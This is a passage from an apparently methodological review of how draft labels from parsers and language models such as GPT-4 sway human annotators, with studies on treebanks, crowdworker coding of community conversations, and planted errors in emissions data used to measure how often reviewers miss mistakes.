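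This way of choosing gold labels has two weaknesses. A label on which all four annotators agreed became gold without further review, so a mistake that both people and the parser make could survive. The assisted annotators also agreed with each other more often than the unassisted ones did, so the guideline writers would more often have seen two votes for the parser's answer and one for each of two alternatives. The paper does not mention hiding from them which annotations had started from the parser's draft. If they gave weight to the number of votes, the gold labels would have moved towards the parser's answers and made the assisted labels look more accurate.

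### Why did the studies reach different conclusions?

Chance is not a good explanation. The comparison without other help is too small to rule out a loss of about one point, but across all four types of support, the Czech annotators gave the right head to 97.1% of words with drafts and 96.8% without. A loss as large as the 1.4 to 1.8 points estimated from the English judges' choices is therefore unlikely, at least when measured against the Czech gold labels.

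The Czech parser was more accurate than the English parsers, Turbo and RBG. Its labelled attachment score was about 91 on similar text, though it did less well in the experiment because the project had changed some annotation rules. Turbo and RBG, which were trained on ordinary web text, scored about 82 on the learner essays, so the English reviewers had more errors to find. They changed Turbo's head or relation on about 11% of words, whereas the human gold standard differed from Turbo on about 18%.

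A better parser draft does not necessarily make annotators agree more. In *Influence of preprocessing on dependency syntax annotation*, Skjærholt (2013) had two trained linguists correct analyses of Norwegian sentences from parsers with labelled attachment scores of 46.7, 68.1 and 83.5. Agreement on heads stayed between 96.1% and 96.8%, while agreement on relations rose slightly, from 96.0% with the worst parser to 97.1% with the best. Skjærholt notes that such a rise could mean that the annotators were closer to the right analysis or that the parser had influenced them more. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

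Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, measured accuracy. They trained eight versions of a tagger on different amounts of text, producing drafts that were 66.5% to 96.4% accurate. In one experiment, two annotators tagged 50 sentences by hand. Later they corrected drafts of the same sentences, half from the best tagger and half from one that was 81.6% accurate.

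| | By hand | With draft |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, 96.4% tagger | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Second annotator, 96.4% tagger | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| First annotator, 81.6% tagger | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Second annotator, 81.6% tagger | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The best drafts helped the less accurate annotator and made little difference to the other. The weaker drafts made the more accurate annotator worse. These mistakes were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attribute them to lapses in concentration, and both annotators said they had concentrated more without drafts. With only two people and 25 sentences in each half, these figures are weak evidence about annotators in general, but they suggest that the effect depends on how the draft's accuracy compares with the annotator's.

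A lack of training cannot explain the bias in the English study, because its student annotators had seven months of training and practice. In a 2009 study of Hindi and Bangla cited by Fort and Sagot, Dandapat and colleagues found that drafts influence untrained annotators more than trained ones, so less experienced annotators might have shown a stronger bias than these students did. Greater expertise may have helped the Czech annotators, but the experiment did not compare people with different levels of training.

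**The studies judged quality in different ways.** They also differed in how much human work went into the labels made without drafts:

| Study | People behind each label made from scratch | Standard of quality | Labels made with drafts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and colleagues | 1 | Converted and corrected Brown Corpus tags | better |
| Fort and Sagot | 1 | Penn Treebank tags | better or worse, depending on annotator and draft |
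| Mikulová and colleagues | 1 | Four annotations, with differences settled by guideline writers | about as good |
| Berzak and colleagues | 2 | Judges who did not know the source | worse |

Only one study found drafts harmful overall. It was also the only one in which a second person checked the labels made from scratch, and the only one whose judges did not know each label's source. Because it made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the result. The extra check would have improved the labels made from scratch, while the other studies' standards may have favoured drafts. For example, Fort and Sagot scored annotators against Penn Treebank tags, which people had made by correcting a tagger's output. Their own tagger had also been trained on these tags. They found that their better annotator's work by hand was more accurate than this reference.

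An experiment to separate the two effects would need the same number of people to produce each kind of label. Two people could annotate and review from scratch while two others corrected a draft one after the other, and independent judges could assess both results.

The Czech experiment did not test whether a parser scores higher on its own corrected output, so it does not contradict the finding that it does. Overall accuracy can stay the same while more of the errors in the labels match the parser's. Suppose a parser is right on 900 of 1,000 words. Annotators correct 50 of its errors, overlook the other 50 and make no new ones. Their labels are 95% accurate, and the parser scores 95% on them. Blind labels with 50 unrelated errors would also be 95% accurate, but the parser would score only about 86% on them. The two sets are equally good for studying Czech grammar, but the assisted set is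 much worse for ranking parsers.

### Repeated errors are harder to find

A draft can change the kind of error annotators make. Without drafts, the more accurate annotator in the study by Fort and Sagot made scattered errors. With the best tagger's drafts, the same person made fewer kinds of error but repeatedly tagged past participles as adjectives, an error the tagger also tended to make.

The counts are small. Each annotator made this error four times in the 25 sentences with the best drafts. The more accurate annotator had not made it at all when tagging all 50 sentences by hand, so the tagger was probably responsible for that annotator's four errors. The less accurate annotator had made it nine times by hand and already seemed prone to it.

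Adjudication can correct scattered slips, because annotators usually disagree on them, but not a wrong tag that both accept from a draft. In this experiment, agreement rose from 0.947 when annotators tagged by hand to 0.983 when they corrected the best drafts. The measure differs from Cohen's kappa only in how it estimates chance agreement. Some of the rise reflects real improvement by the second annotator, but any participle that both annotators wrongly left tagged as an adjective also counted as agreement.

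With the weaker tagger, agreement was 0.944, almost the same as by hand, even though the first annotator had become 2.3 points less accurate.

Fort and Sagot recommend finding out which errors a tagger tends to make and warning annotators about them. Builders can find these errors by comparing the tagger's drafts with a small set of blind labels before the main work begins. The Penn Treebank's correction tool kept the tagger's original tag next to each correction until the final release, which made it possible to check which drafts people had changed. To check for undercorrection, where people accept wrong drafts, builders also need labels from people who have not seen the drafts.

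### Different drafts for each annotator

A newer project tried to prevent a shared draft from inflating agreement. *Pre-annotation Matters* (Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, 2025) describes a treebank built for Alsatian, a group of Germanic dialects in north-eastern France for which no parser existed. The drafts came from parsers for German and related dialects and from Mistral Large, a general-purpose language model. For each sentence, the two annotators received different drafts chosen at random. They worked separately, then discussed their differences after each batch and agreed on a final version.

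Kappa for parts of speech was at least 0.90 in every batch. This is stronger evidence of reliability than the same value would be if the annotators had started from a shared draft. The annotators also became more consistent over the four months, probably in part because their discussions improved the guidelines.

Comparing the drafts with the final labels gives a rough measure of how much the drafts influenced each annotator. Before discussion, the annotators kept about 92% of Mistral's part-of-speech tags, but only 89% of Mistral's tags matched the final version. The other drafts show a similar gap, roughly three to five percentage points, for both tags and heads with relations. The annotators had apparently accepted some draft labels that they gave up once they saw a colleague's answer. If they had shared a draft, they might have accepted many of the same errors and never discussed them.

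Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the annotators corrected worse drafts more heavily. But the study had no blind labels for comparison, so it could not show whether the drafts had made the final treebank better or worse.

Giving annotators drafts from different programs does not help with errors that all the programs make. In one Alsatian sentence meaning that Mister Hamel stood up all pale, every draft mislabelled a past tense as a form of "to be" followed by a description, and labelled the word for "all" as an adverb, although the guidelines required an adjective. Two annotators who each accepted such a label would agree on it even though they had seen different drafts.

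Berzak and colleagues used their finding about shared labels to propose another procedure, in which people review a draft only where several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. Turbo and RBG disagreed on the head or relation of about one word in eight, so this might keep most of the time saving. The team did not test the procedure. It would remove the errors specific to one parser, which did the most damage, but leave the errors that parsers share. The judges still preferred the human choice for heads on which both parsers agreed.

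Some projects have only one annotator, so they have no agreement to report. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, describes nine rounds of work on inventories from medieval Marseille, written in a mixture of Latin and Occitan. In each round, an expert corrected a model's drafts of 200 sentences, and the corrections went into training the next model. Over 33 hours of annotation, the labelled attachment score rose from 48 to 92, and the share of words that needed correction fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%. Pizzorno suggests using this share to decide when to stop.

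The large rise in the parser's score indicates that better drafts explain much of the fall in corrections. But the correction rate would also fall if the expert became more willing to accept the drafts. An accepted error can enter the training data and return in later drafts, where the expert may accept it again. Annotating a few sentences from scratch in each round would show whether the drafts were still improving or the expert was accepting more of their errors.

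## Crowdworkers shown suggested labels for community conversations

Linguists can often say which analysis of a sentence is right, but several answers may be defensible when annotators label the themes of a conversation or the feelings in a text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how much a language model's suggestions change such labels. They also measured how much a model's score rises when researchers test it against labels it suggested.

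### How the experiment worked

Schroeder and colleagues took 400 quotes from small-group discussions. Half came from New York, where residents talked in 2022 about the help they had received during the pandemic and how they had decided about Covid vaccination. Community workers then wrote a codebook (a list of labels with definitions) that had 20 labels under seven themes, such as vaccine hesitancy. The other half came from discussions held in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election, which had a codebook of 41 labels. Annotators could give a quote several labels or none.

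The annotators were crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks. Five of them labelled each quote in each condition, and a label became the crowd's decision if at least three chose it. The New York quotes had four conditions:

- **Blind:** workers saw no suggestions.
- **Text:** a list headed "Suggested tags" appeared below the quote.
- **Text with disclosure:** the heading was "Suggested tags from AI".
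- **Pre-highlighted:** the form opened with the suggested answers highlighted.

GPT-4 made these suggestions. The researchers repeated the text condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, and ran the blind and text conditions on the Boston quotes. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each worker took part in only one condition, so practice in one could not affect the results of another.

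This design has seven groups. Each worker labelled 20 quotes, so each group needed 50 workers, for a total of 350. The published abstract of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* also gives 350, but an earlier preprint gives 410. The larger number may include workers whose unfinished tasks were reassigned, or the 35 people in a preliminary test of agreement.

### More confidence but no time saved

Workers took longer when they saw suggestions, though the researchers had expected them to be faster. They spent 54 seconds on each New York quote without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's. On the Boston quotes, the average was 72 seconds without suggestions and 84 with them. Workers who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the added time.

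On the New York quotes, workers with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community, but their performance on check questions did not change significantly. These questions used quotes on which almost everyone in the preliminary test had agreed, and workers failed 11.6% of them overall. Such easy questions can identify inattentive workers, but they can't show whether suggestions improved judgement on difficult quotes.

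### How often the crowd chose the suggested labels

To measure how the suggestions affected the labels, Schroeder and colleagues calculated the overlap for each quote, which is the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the crowd also chose. If GPT-4 suggested four labels and the crowd chose three of them plus two others, the overlap would be 75%. They averaged this over the quotes for which GPT-4 suggested at least one label. For the blind group, they compared the crowd's labels with the same GPT-4 suggestions, which those workers had never seen.

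| Workers who had to choose the label | Blind | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Pre-highlighting produced the 38% figure for unanimous choices. Workers rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the heading mentioned AI. With Llama's suggestions, the overlaps were 65%, 53% and 30%.

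These figures are not kappas, because they compare the crowd with the model rather than workers with one another, do not correct for chance and ignore any label the model did not suggest. The researchers measured Krippendorff's alpha only in the preliminary test, where agreement was low to medium depending on the label. They argue that giving several annotators the same suggestions necessarily raises such measures. The jump in unanimous choices supports this for the suggested labels, but they did not compare alpha or kappa with and without suggestions.

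The overlaps also limit how often an average worker could have chosen a suggested label. The average number of workers who chose it is the share of labels chosen by at least one worker, plus the share chosen by at least two, and so on up to five. The table gives the last three shares, and the first two must lie between the share for at least three workers and 100%. An average worker therefore chose 30% to 54% of GPT-4's labels when blind and 65% to 78% after seeing them. In the copying model, these ranges imply a copying rate between about a quarter and two thirds.

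Individual workers thus left out at least a fifth of the suggestions, but the majority vote kept more than four fifths. Workers often rejected different suggestions, and a label still passed the vote if only one or two of them rejected it. Showing that each annotator rejects some suggestions therefore does little to show that the majority-vote labels are independent of them.

### A model's score on labels it suggested

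The researchers then treated the crowd's decisions as gold labels and scored the models with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. For one label, precision is the share of the model's uses that the crowd also made. Recall is the share of the crowd's uses that the model also made. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is 1 when the model and the crowd give the label to exactly the same quotes, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. The researchers calculated it for each of the 20 New York labels and averaged the results.

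GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 on the blind labels and 0.79 on labels from workers who had seen its text suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on labels that it had suggested. Neither model's answers had changed, so the whole increase came from the gold labels. Its size varied widely, as these examples for GPT-4 show:

| Label | F1 on blind labels | F1 on labels made with its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
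| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Mistrust or skepticism | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

"Basing decisions on data" applies when a speaker mentions considering data, research or evidence in deciding about vaccination. Blind crowds gave it to 4 of the 200 quotes. Crowds with text suggestions gave it to 19. The F1 scores make it possible to work out what happened:

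| | Blind | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes to which GPT-4 gave the label | 18 | 18 |
| Quotes to which the crowd gave it | 4 | 19 |
| Quotes to which both gave it | 4 | 15 |
| Precision | 22% | 83% |
| Recall | 100% | 79% |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

Schroeder and colleagues report the crowd's totals and the F1 scores. If both scores cover the same GPT-4 suggestions, only a count of 18 suggestions fits these figures. The preprint lists 12 elsewhere, but 12 suggestions could not produce an F1 above 0.77 against 19 crowd labels.

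On this reconstruction, four of the 19 quotes received the label even though GPT-4 had not suggested it for them. The two crowds were different people, so this may be chance. Workers may also have seen the label suggested for other quotes and begun to apply it more broadly. Comparing each quote's final label with GPT-4's suggestion for that quote would miss this influence.

The change could also mislead someone studying what the residents thought. In the blind labels, data was the rarest of three personal reasons behind vaccination decisions, far behind not wanting to catch the virus (21 quotes) and getting back to normal (16). With suggestions, data tied for second. A health department could draw opposite conclusions about whether evidence matters much to people, depending on which labels it used.

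The assisted labels are not necessarily worse. A blind worker had to consider 20 possible labels for every quote, and at least three workers had to choose the same label for it to count, so blind crowds probably missed some that applied. Llama's average F1 against GPT-4's labels was 0.62, higher than either model's score against the blind crowd's labels. Both models may have correctly applied labels that people missed, or both may have applied the definitions in a way that people did not. The community workers who wrote the codebook had also labelled quotes from the discussions. Comparing both sets of crowd labels with theirs would have helped to show which explanation was right, but the experiment used the blind crowd's labels as its standard.

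Even if GPT-4's suggestions improved the labels, those labels would be a poor way to compare GPT-4 with other models. GPT-4 and Llama were almost tied on the blind labels, but GPT-4 would probably have a clear lead on labels made with its suggestions, since Llama often disagreed with them. The researchers did not measure this lead because, among the labels made with suggestions, they scored each model only on those made with its own. Parsers gained a similar advantage on treebanks made by correcting their output, and some safety benchmarks are circular in the same way.

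A model's answers can also enter the gold labels after people have finished. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three annotators classified tweets after seeing a model's labels for individual phrases but not its label for the whole tweet. The researchers then calculated kappa between the human majority and the model. Where no two annotators agreed, which happened for about 10% of tweets in the detailed categories, they used a model prediction as the human label. This tends to raise kappa, because some of the "human" labels come from a model.

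### Could practice explain the rise in agreement?

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had annotators label social media comments about the housing market for the level of concern, the factors affecting affordability, and what commenters blamed or hoped would help. The same annotators worked without a model in the first round and corrected a language model's draft labels in the second.

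Agreement was much higher in the second round. The annotators also used labels at significantly different rates and in different combinations. The model's labels did not shift similarly, which suggests that differences between the two rounds' comments were not the cause. Francis and colleagues conclude that the drafts made annotations converge and eroded the annotators' subjectivity.

However, the drafts always came second, as in the Penn Treebank experiment, so practice may explain part of the rise. Research on repeated annotation suggests that experience can have anywhere from a negligible to a large effect.

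In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a longer period of annotation. They became faster, but Krippendorff's alpha rose only from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose slightly among experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and not at all among the others. If practice affected the housing annotators in the same way, it would explain very little of a large rise in their agreement.

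*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a contrasting result. Annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later scored 250 of the texts again. Their initial scores had correlated weakly, but their second scores correlated at 0.678 (1 would be a perfect linear match). Each annotator's new scores were closer to the other person's new scores than to their own old ones. Part of the rise in correlation may be a statistical effect. The 250 texts included some on which the annotators had initially differed by more than 50 points, and such extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement even without any learning.

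Practice could therefore account for some of the change that Francis and colleagues observed, and we cannot tell how much from their design. They could have separated practice from the effect of the drafts by having half the annotators start with drafts, or by having a separate group complete two blind rounds. The crowdworker experiment does not have this weakness, so it is stronger evidence that suggestions themselves change labels.

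### Studies with smaller effects

Gutiérrez and colleagues had annotators label surveillance-style video and varied whether they worked first with or without drafts. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which compares how two people divide a clip into labelled segments. Like kappa, it is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance agreement. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 with drafts, while agreement with the human consensus was 0.63 without drafts and 0.64 with them.

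Most of the added agreement seems to be about timing. When annotators marked the same event, their end times varied about 40% less with drafts and their start times about 27% less. The variety of event labels was almost unchanged, and the variety of "normal" and "abnormal" labels fell only slightly. Annotators left 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and reversed the normal or abnormal label on 32%, so they were not accepting everything, but people who edit a draft can still be influenced by it.

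The interface may have helped. *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the study, reports that annotators had to copy a suggested segment to their own timeline before they could edit it. This step may have made them think about whether they wanted the segment.

The comparison with the consensus is weaker evidence that the drafts did no harm, because three of the six annotations behind each consensus came from people who had seen drafts. Any bias towards the model in those three annotations would also have shifted the consensus towards it. Comparing the assisted annotations with only the three blind ones would be a better test.

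In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLM assistance makes labels less varied in a task where they expect people to differ. The task uses FrameNet, a database that groups words by the scene, or frame, they bring to mind. "Buy" and "sell", for example, present the same exchange from different perspectives. Five trained annotators labelled frames in Brazilian television news, first by hand and then by correcting a program's drafts on sentences they had not seen before.

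The annotators used more distinct frames with drafts, averaging 81 per document compared with 68 by hand. Most of the increase comes from labelling more sentences, though the researchers interpret it as greater diversity. Annotators working by hand left many sentences unlabelled in three of the 12 documents, and these three account for 143 of the 156 additional frames. In one of them, annotators labelled only 3 sentences by hand, compared with 20 with drafts. In the other nine documents, the totals were almost equal, at 685 frames by hand and 698 with drafts. The drafts therefore helped annotators cover more of the text and did not noticeably reduce variety.

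Annotators accepted only 6.6% of the draft annotations unchanged and deleted 19.7%. Annotation was only about two minutes faster per sentence, from an average of 15, and practice may explain the difference because the drafts came second. The corrected annotations had an average similarity to the drafts of 0.78, compared with 0.63 for the blind annotations. The higher similarity could mean that annotators kept good labels or that they overlooked bad ones, and the study had no gold standard to show which. Only one person annotated each sentence in each condition, so the study provides no evidence about agreement between annotators.

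Belcavello and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment by Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder that did have a gold standard. In that experiment, draft frame labels improved overall quality but did not change the kinds of errors people made or save a significant amount of time.

Langner and colleagues reported the smallest effect, with agreement falling only slightly when they hid the model's emotion labels from their two annotators. But the annotators had already worked with the labels in view before this blind test. The paper does not make clear whether they saw the same 40 fragments again. If they did, they may have remembered some of the model's answers.

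The researchers also report positive specific agreement, which has the same formula as F1. It was 0.79 between the two annotators, 0.82 between the model and one of them, and 0.80 between the model and the other. Both annotators agreed with the model more than with each other, as they would if both had copied some of its labels. This could also happen without copying if the model gave the most typical answers, so we can't tell from these scores how much the suggested labels influenced the annotators.

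### Does subjectivity explain the different results?

Subjectivity alone does not predict the smallest reported effect, which came from one of the most subjective tasks. In a very small study, Langner and colleagues asked annotators for intuitive judgements and gave them no definitions of the 24 emotions and other qualities. Suggestions would seem likely to have a larger effect on such a task, because a person with no firm answer has less reason to reject them.

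How much the suggested labels differ from people's own answers may matter more, since suggestions can't change much if people would have chosen the same labels anyway. Langner's annotators agreed with the model about as often as with each other, whereas crowdworkers in the conversation experiment who saw no suggestions chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels.

The results for individual labels in that experiment fit this explanation. For the ten labels with the lowest F1 on the blind data, GPT-4's score rose by an average of 0.38 when the crowd saw its suggestions. For the other ten, it rose by 0.26. The suggestions closed 56% of the gap to a perfect score in the lower group and 66% in the higher one. The lower group therefore gained more because it had more room to rise, not because its suggestions influenced the crowd more. These comparisons are rough, since some labels applied to only a few quotes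 and a score that was low by chance can rise when measured again.

How subjective the labels are also depends partly on the instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which different groups of 20 people judged, without suggested labels, whether the same 200 tweets were hate speech. Fleiss's kappa was 0.20 in a group whose instructions left room for personal beliefs and 0.78 in a group told to apply detailed criteria.

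Unclear instructions may have contributed to the low agreement between blind crowds and GPT-4. The codebook, as printed in the preprint, uses the same sentence about a church helping someone find childcare to illustrate both fear of the virus and the influence of civic organisations, where it fits better. Annotators in the video study, however, had a training session and a definition of "abnormal" as anything criminal, accidental or catastrophic, which gave them a reason to overrule a draft.

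The annotators also differed in experience. The FrameNet annotators were trained and rewrote most of what the program gave them. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be especially open to suggestion and that specialists, or people who know the community, might resist it more. None of these studies compared specialists with crowdworkers on the same drafts, so they cannot separate the effect of expertise from those of the task, the model and the interface.

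Subjectivity matters when judging whether higher agreement is good. In a sentence about children who "started going to school", a FrameNet annotator can reasonably treat school as a destination or as an activity. If a suggested label leads everyone to choose "destination", kappa rises without anyone making a mistake, but the dataset no longer records that people read the sentence in two ways. Researchers who want one consistent label may accept that loss, but those studying how people differ lose the information they set out to collect.

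## Which planted errors reviewers miss in emissions data

A company's greenhouse gas emissions are less open to interpretation than the themes of a conversation, because the company's report either gives a certain figure or it doesn't. Researchers can therefore show people a draft label they know is wrong and count how many notice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people, who each checked ten emissions figures presented as AI output.

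### Checking an answer that is already there

Survey researchers faced the same problem long before language models. In many surveys, coders sort written answers into standard categories, and a second person checks their codes. Survey researchers call this dependent verification if the checker can see the first coder's choice, and independent verification if not. Assisted and blind labels differ in the same way.

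Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that dependent checkers missed at least half of the coding errors. In a similar test, people who checked lists of homes added only 81% of the missing homes. Independent verification finds more errors, but it costs more, is harder to organise and produces some errors of its own.

Lyberg and colleagues suggested that checkers miss errors because they try to save effort, rely on mental shortcuts, trust sources they like, and assume there is some logic behind what they see. Beck and colleagues turned three of these ideas into predictions about AI suggestions. They predicted that people would correct less if correcting took more work, that their first impression of the AI would affect later decisions, and that their attitudes to AI would matter. They also predicted that a bonus for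 accuracy would make people more careful.

### How the experiment worked

Participants saw a table from a company report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," then marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.

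The researchers wrote the experiment's suggestions by hand, imitating errors that GPT-4 had made in an earlier project. Some wrong figures had an altered digit, and others belonged to a different year or scope. The rest broke the labelling rules, which accept only absolute totals that cover the whole company.

The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, with three factors and two versions of each. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight combinations.

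| What varied | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to reject a figure | Mark it as incorrect | Mark it as incorrect and type the right value |
| First three suggestions | All right | All wrong |
| Pay | Fixed fee | Fixed fee, plus £0.75 for the most accurate 10% |

Everyone then checked the same seven remaining tables, of which four had wrong suggestions and three had right ones. Only these seven counted towards the results, which the researchers measured with two error rates:

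undercorrection = wrong drafts accepted / all wrong drafts

overcorrection = right drafts rejected / all right drafts

A participant who accepted one of the four wrong figures and rejected one of the three right ones would have an undercorrection rate of 25%, an overcorrection rate of 33% and an accuracy of 5/7, or 71%.

### Two approvals of the same wrong value

Participants caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the labelling rules. If two reviewers miss errors independently at these rates, the chance that both approve a wrong value is the square of the miss rate:

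| Error | One reviewer misses it | Both approve it | Both reject it | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered digit | 18% | 3% | 67% | 30% |
| Wrong year or scope | 23% | 5% | 59% | 35% |
| Broken labelling rule | 69% | 48% | 10% | 43% |

When two reviewers agree, they are right 95% of the time about an altered digit but only 17% of the time about a rule error. Adding a third reviewer would not help with a rule error, because a majority of three would approve it 77% of the time, more often than a single reviewer does.

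Participants could also agree in rejecting a correct value. The suggested Scope 2 figure for the technology company BlackBerry was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it. They had to know that companies can calculate these emissions from either their own electricity contracts or the local grid average to recognise the figure as correct. At that rate, two independent reviewers would both reject it 62% of the time.

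Kappa would barely reflect these shared mistakes. Participants were right on about 67% of the scored figures. If the four wrong figures included one of each type, and the two correct figures other than BlackBerry's were equally easy, two randomly chosen participants would make the same decision on 70% of tables, giving a κ of about 0.40. Bakeman's conversion from kappa to accuracy would then put their accuracy at 81%. Without the rule error and the BlackBerry figure, κ would be 0.46 and accuracy 83%, close to the 84% that the conversion gives. Those two tables lower accuracy by 16 points but κ by only 0.06, because most people make the same mistake on them.

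The experiment had no group working without drafts, so it cannot show how much of this the drafts caused. Someone who misunderstood a rule might have chosen the same wrong value unaided. The 31% also appears to come from a single table in a report by the airline JetBlue, so other rule errors could be much easier or harder to catch.

### Effort, first impressions, pay and attitudes

Having to type the right value made people reject fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also more of the right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference disappeared in a regression that held the other factors constant.

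The regression may have hidden a small benefit because it held time constant, among other factors. People took longer when they had to type corrections, according to *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the study. If the extra time made them more careful, comparing people who took equally long would remove that gain. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the drafts and another supply the right values, so that rejecting a draft takes no more work than accepting it.

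Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start, rather than three right ones, made no clear difference to how well people caught later errors. They may have judged each figure afresh, or had opinions of AI too firm for three examples to change.

The bonus had no clear effect either. It was small, only one person in ten could win it, and money can't help someone apply a rule they don't understand.

**Attitudes to AI** did matter. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical accepted fewer wrong figures and rejected more right ones, but were more accurate overall. The participants who had not taken the survey, who are the kind of crowdworkers a benchmark builder would normally recruit, performed much like those who were favourable to AI.

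The abstract is more dramatic than these results. Beck and colleagues write in it that requiring corrections reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions, but they don't mention that people also rejected fewer right suggestions or that accuracy did not fall. "Reduced engagement" is also a questionable description of people who took longer on the task.

They also call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors, but the regression table in the thesis does not support that ranking. Converted roughly to percentage points, participants with more favourable attitudes than the median were about 3 points less accurate than those below it. The fastest quarter of participants were about 6 points less accurate than the rest, and Black participants were about 8 points less accurate than Asian American participants, a gap the study was not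 designed to explain. The later paper divides attitudes into four groups instead of two, which could produce a larger difference between the extremes. But the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may have made them more accurate. When Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) published the study in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, they softened the abstract's wording but kept the claim about the strongest predictor.

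The participants were crowdworkers in the United States, and experts would probably have caught more of the rule errors. Ten tables may also be too few to show the effects of fatigue, and having to type corrections could deter reviewers more over hundreds of items.

### Planting errors in a real project

Benchmark builders can use the same method to measure how many errors their own reviewers miss. They take items whose gold labels they already trust, give some of them wrong draft labels and others right ones, and mix them into the ordinary work. The reviewers' decisions on these items give the undercorrection and overcorrection rates, and the builders restore the right labels before release. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading planted errors through the whole task, which would also show whether reviewers become less careful.

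The undercorrection rate helps estimate how many errors remain. If reviewers miss a share u of wrong drafts, about u / (1 − u) get through for each one they catch. At the rates in the experiment, this is 0.2 for altered digits and 2.2 for rule errors.

For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed US regulations, one of the researchers checked a sample of the model's labels and upheld 97 of the 102 that could be decided. The checker could see the model's labels, and the researchers note that this was not a blind re-annotation. If the checker caught every error, 95% of the labels were right. If the checker missed half the errors, as the survey coders did, about ten labels were wrong and 90% were right. At the 69% miss rate for rule errors, about 16 were wrong and 84% were right. Those miss rates come from other tasks, and one of the benchmark's own builders may have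 been more careful. Planting errors in the sample would have measured this checker's miss rate.

The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. If builders plant only altered digits, they may measure an undercorrection rate of 18% when most of the real errors are rule errors, which reviewers miss 69% of the time. Reporting a rate for each type of error is therefore better than reporting a single average. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) takes this approach with AI reviewers of research manuscripts, using 145 planted errors of several types, such as a number in the abstract that contradicts the results, or a reversed conclusion.

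*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prevalence effect", in which people miss more of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare. In the experiment, four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, whereas a good model might be wrong on one draft in twenty. Builders who plant too many errors may therefore make their reviewers look more careful than they normally are. If they plant few, they need many items to estimate the miss rate precisely. Even with 100 decisions on planted errors of one type, a measured miss rate of 69% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

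Attention checks are not a substitute for planted errors. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech labelling, researchers inserted between 3 and 10 checks per 100 items that told annotators which answers to select. One annotator passed them but had an average κ of only 0.13 with the other annotators on one of the two questions. Still, a failed check can be a useful warning. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, even though passing earned a bonus.

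Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their decision was right or wrong, so time records would not have shown which errors they missed.

Even well-designed planted errors leave some problems hidden:

- Builders can plant only errors that they recognise. If they have misunderstood a rule themselves, they will count reviewers who share the misunderstanding as correct.
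- A model's real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, because models often fail on items that are also difficult for people.
- Where several labels are defensible, reviewers can catch every planted error and still follow the model's preferences, as the crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* may have done. Finding that influence requires a sample of blind labels.

### When two approvals make a gold label

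The gold labels for the experiment came from a dataset described in another part of Beck's thesis. In *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 extract emissions figures from 139 company reports. Two people without expertise in emissions accounting then separately checked each report's figures against the original document. They corrected errors and added figures GPT-4 had missed, and they could ask for an expert's opinion.

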